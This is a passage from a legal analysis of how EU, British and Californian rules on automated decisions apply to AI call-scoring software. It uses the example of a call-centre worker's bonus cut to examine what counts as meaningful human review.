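The same questions apply to software that recommends calls for coaching. An EU employer using something like AI Coach Assist wouldn't be inferring emotions from voices, which the EU has since largely banned at work. But it would still need a legal basis for analysing all the calls the software picks from, and would have to tell customers and workers about the analysis. The Hungarian decision doesn't bind regulators in other countries, but the rules it applied are the same throughout the EU.

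### The appeal and later enforcement

A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki, who don't name the court or give a date. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025), an earlier edition of the firm's guide, seems to conflict with this. It says companies had appealed against the decisions with Hungary's highest fines, "and quite successfully too", but doesn't specify which appeals succeeded. The remark may refer to the telecoms company Digi. The authority reduced Digi's fine for a data breach from €250,000 to about €208,000 in 2023, after a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. The 2026 edition still lists the Budapest Bank fine at the full 250 million forints, which fits a failed appeal.

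That edition also describes the fine as the highest in Hungary for a GDPR violation. It is about two and a half times the 98 million forints in fines that the authority imposed in all of 2025. The authority has since reviewed the use of AI across the banking sector, including where banks get their training data, how they check their models' accuracy and whether staff use AI tools without approval. CMS mentions no new fine for analysing customer calls.

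## When human involvement counts in law: the EU, Britain and California

Budapest Bank's employees chose which customers to call, but most of the bank's breaches had happened before they looked at the list. Other rules depend directly on whether a person takes a real part in a decision. In the EU, Britain and California, an employer that lets software make an important decision about a worker faces restrictions or owes the worker extra rights. These rules mostly don't apply when managers really make the decision, so it matters a great deal what counts as really making it.

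Suppose Calder Broadband uses the same scoring software at its call centres in Dublin, Manchester and Sacramento, and pays workers a bonus of up to 300 a month in local currency. A worker whose average call score falls below 94 loses 120 of that bonus. Ana averages 90 because the software garbles the company's name on every call, so she loses the 120. The cut could be automatic, a manager could approve it after seeing her score, or a manager could decide on it after grading calls that the software recommended.

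### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about a person "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), EU regulators read this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. The restriction does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

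Like any employer, Calder would struggle to rely on its workers' consent. It would also find it hard to show that automated scoring is necessary to pay the score-based bonus promised in Ana's employment contract, because call centres worked out bonuses for decades from a few calls graded by hand.

Calder could not avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign off each cut as a formality. The regulators' guidelines, first adopted in 2017, require human involvement to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under the article if the manager approves every score.

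The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and passed the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank chose whether to lend.

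Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons. First, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Second, counting the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because SCHUFA would have no duties to them under Article 22 and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

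If Calder's managers cut the bonus almost every time an average falls below 94, a court might treat the score as the decision even though a manager signs each cut. But SCHUFA chose for itself how to score people, whereas a call-scoring vendor usually follows the employer's instructions. Calder would then be responsible for both the score and the cut, so a court would not have to address a gap in responsibility between two companies. Whether the judgment applies in that situation is unsettled, but there is a good argument that it should, since Ana needs to know why she got 90 whichever company is responsible for the score.

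It is also unclear how often a manager has to disagree with the software for the review to count as human involvement. If the software proposes 40 cuts and managers cancel two, a court would still have to work out whether they had properly checked the other 38. The bank's refusal rate in the SCHUFA case doesn't help answer that question.

If Article 22 applies, Ana can find out more about her score. In a February 2025 judgment that Rijo describes, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision. A company that considers these a trade secret can't just refuse to answer and has to put that claim to the regulator or a court. The explanation could show Ana that she was losing 10 marks a call for her greeting.

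Regulators have enforced Article 22 on behalf of workers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes this as the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews.

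Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have reviewed the decisions first. On that view, letting Ana appeal after her bonus is cut wouldn't make the cut a human decision. But Uber's drivers lost all their income from the app, whereas Ana loses only part of a bonus. The case doesn't settle whether her loss is "similarly significant".

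### The AI Act's rules on evaluating workers

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, lists AI meant for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The vendor must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

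A manager's real involvement can free Calder from the restrictions in Article 22. The AI Act requires Calder to provide that involvement, and also to notify workers, however good the manager is.

The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. EU law counts predicting someone's performance at work as profiling, so software that recommends calls would probably be high-risk too, although a vendor might argue that it assesses calls rather than workers.

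None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers AI used in employment.

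Some software will escape for longer. The duties will cover a system that was already on the market or in use before the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. What matters is when the vendor first sold that type and model, according to the new regulation's preamble. Calder could therefore buy a product in 2028 that had been on sale since 2026 and still be exempt, as long as the design stayed the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

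That exemption may not last long, because vendors often replace the language model inside their products. A new model could change which workers lose marks even if every screen looked the same, so there is a strong case for calling the replacement a significant change, though the regulation doesn't settle the question.

### The ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. If software in Dublin lowered Ana's score because her voice sounded irritated, using it would be unlawful even if a manager carefully reviewed the score.

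Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its workers' emotions, such as anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking customers' emotions. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for a worker's own training, if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect the worker's assessment or promotion.

The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Software that labels Ana "irritated" from the words in a transcript would therefore fall outside the ban, though it could cost her the same 120 as voice analysis and may be no more accurate.

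The Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly than the Commission does, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and the ban itself mentions inferring emotions but not biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Many products also combine a transcript with pauses, interruptions or speaking speed. If such a product estimates frustration from how often Ana interrupts, it is unclear whether the ban covers it.

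The ban might also not apply if Calder measured anger in customers' voices and lowered the scores of workers whose customers sounded angry. The software would be inferring the customers' emotions, not Ana's, even though she would lose the money. From December 2027 the high-risk duties would cover this use.

Britain has no equivalent ban. Pannini and Benassi note that it has no AI-specific legislation, whereas the EU's AI Act will bring in rules on human oversight. They want Britain to set stricter requirements for meaningful human oversight.

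### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain's general test for automated decisions comes from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Employers may make significant decisions this way, but they must tell the worker about them and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health.

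The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, described this change from the EU's approach as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Calder would need an exception before it could cut Ana's bonus automatically in Dublin, but in Manchester it would usually need only the safeguards.

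The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It tells people to consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling. The ICO filled in the details in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
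- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

These criteria apply to each decision about a person, so Calder couldn't check five of its 40 bonus cuts and claim that a human had decided all 40. A person who only designs the system or only enters the data doesn't count as involved. The employer should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

Two of the ICO's examples are close to Ana's case. In one, a factory's software predicts a worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result. The ICO treats this as a solely automated decision that can have significant effects. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, but the decision is a human one because a human resources manager reviews the data and issues the warning.

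A manager who cuts Ana's bonus after seeing her 90 is in a different position from the manager who issues the warning, because an arrival time is a simple fact, while a call score is the software's judgement of how Ana worked. To check the 90, her manager would have to examine some of the calls or the answers behind the score, since the number alone doesn't show whether it is right.

The software produces the 90 by evaluating Ana's work, so Calder could not successfully argue that people made the decision in advance when they chose the 94 threshold and the 120 penalty. The ICO does accept that software may merely apply a human rule, as when a terminal rejects payment cards that a shop has decided not to take.

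The ICO's guidance is more helpful than the EU cases on whether £120 is enough to matter. It lists financial circumstances, employment and scores that affect a person's professional standing among the things an employer should consider. The ICO also recognises that the same decision can affect people differently. One worker may hardly notice a loss of £120, while another needs it for rent. Unless Calder can reliably tell them apart, it should apply the safeguards to both.

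None of this guidance is final. The ICO plans to use it in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the Privacy Laws & Business newsletter *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still carried an article on what to expect from that code. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also change the test by specifying situations that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could make it much stricter or much weaker.

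### California's rules and a vetoed bill

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written its own test for human involvement, but employers don't have to comply with the rules until 1 January 2027 (*California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, "substantially replaces" means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

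Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager in Sacramento who understood the scores, checked some of Ana's calls and could restore her bonus would probably pass this test, but one who saw only a list of averages would fail.

The regulations name bonuses among the pay decisions they cover, so Ana wouldn't have to show that losing $120 was significant. Where the rules apply, the employer has to assess the risks, give notice before using the technology and respond to requests for information about it. In some cases, it must also let people opt out. Littler, an employment law firm, notes that the rules generally apply only to mid-sized and large for-profit employers.

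However, Ana may not be able to opt out. An employer that uses the technology only to allocate work or set pay needn't offer an opt-out if the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Calder would have trouble showing that its software works if the software can't recognise the company's name. The discrimination condition could matter even more to workers whose accents the software transcribes badly, although they would need evidence about whole groups of workers to prove discrimination.

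An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have applied to many managers who rely on a score. Some critics feared that this definition would include spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency then narrowed the definition. The concern about calculators was reasonable, but the agency could have excluded them and kept tools that judge people. By narrowing the definition, California dropped a rule similar to the SCHUFA judgment, under which a score can count as the decision even when someone else makes the final choice.

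In 2025 California's legislature also passed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other evidence. Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. Even if he had signed it, these limits might not have covered Ana, because an ordinary bonus formula may not count as discipline.

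### One bonus cut under each arrangement

The likely results for Ana are:

| How Calder cuts the bonus | EU, under Article 22 | Britain | California, from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software cuts it automatically | Banned without an exception, if the loss is significant | Allowed with safeguards, if the loss is significant | Allowed, with notice and other duties |
| Manager sees the score and approves the cut without checking | Probably the same as an automatic cut | Probably the same as an automatic cut | Probably the same as an automatic cut |
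| Manager sees the score and checks the evidence before deciding | Probably outside Article 22, with some doubt after SCHUFA | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| Manager grades recommended calls and decides from the grades | Probably outside Article 22 | Probably outside the rules | Probably outside the rules |

The "score shown to a manager" arrangement has two rows because its legal status depends on what the manager does. Checking the evidence is also harder to define when the evidence is a monthly average. Regulators are unlikely to expect Ana's manager to listen to a whole month of calls.

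A much smaller check could still be a real one. The manager could see that Ana lost most of her marks on the greeting, play the first ten seconds of 20 calls and hear that she named the company every time. The listening would take less than four minutes. The ICO objects to spot checks because they leave some decisions unreviewed, but here the manager would review every bonus decision. However, none of the three jurisdictions has settled how many calls a manager must sample, and a fault that affects one call in 50 would be much easier to miss than Ana's.

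Call recommendation does well under all three tests because a person listens to the calls and grades them. Managers may also pass most of the flagged calls, whereas a low credit score led to a refusal in almost all cases. But if Ana's bonus depends on her grades for flagged calls, the software's choice of calls can still cost her money, because those calls make her work look worse than it is. The tests focus on how a person reaches the decision and don't clearly cover software that chooses unrepresentative evidence for that person.

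Real human involvement can also leave a worker with fewer rights. In Manchester, Ana has a statutory right to contest an automatic cut, but these rules give her no such right if a manager reviews her calls properly and still makes the wrong decision. She keeps her general data protection rights, and may have a grievance procedure or a union agreement. The AI Act will reduce this problem in the EU, because its notice and oversight duties apply even when a manager decides.

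The British rules also give Calder a financial reason to make the cuts automatically. If a proper review takes an hour, reviewing 40 cuts takes 40 hours, but if Calder makes them automatically and five workers contest them, the reviews take only five hours. Workers who can't see why they lost marks will contest fewer cuts, so how much the right to contest protects them depends largely on the information Calder gives them.

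### Do these tests invite token review?

The main objection is that these tests encourage employers to add a person who has no effect on the decision. A manager's signature takes little effort and can remove the worker's right to contest the decision, and experiments have found that reviewers often fail to correct an AI's errors.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many firms with automated hiring were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers didn't realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings aren't about call centres, but a manager with a long list of scores is in much the same position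 as a recruiter with a long list of applicants.

The rules are meant to prevent human review from becoming a formality. The EU guidelines reject token review, and the Court of Justice wanted to stop organisations from getting around Article 22 by describing a score as only preparation for a human decision. The ICO and the California agency require a reviewer with the knowledge and authority to change the result. The AI Act will require vendors to help reviewers guard against automation bias.

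These answers deal fairly well with the manager who never looks. Calder's records would show that he approved 40 cuts in two minutes, and a regulator could treat those cuts as automatic. The answers are less effective against a manager who listens to the calls, has full authority and still gives too much weight to the 90 he saw first. He satisfies all five of the ICO's criteria, none of which requires the employer to measure how many wrong scores its reviewers catch.

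The ICO suggested something closer to such a measure in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted regular monitoring to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a regulator that looked only at agreement rates would penalise reviewers of accurate software. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the system without being penalised. None of the three jurisdictions expressly requires employers to test their reviewers with planted errors or blind grading.
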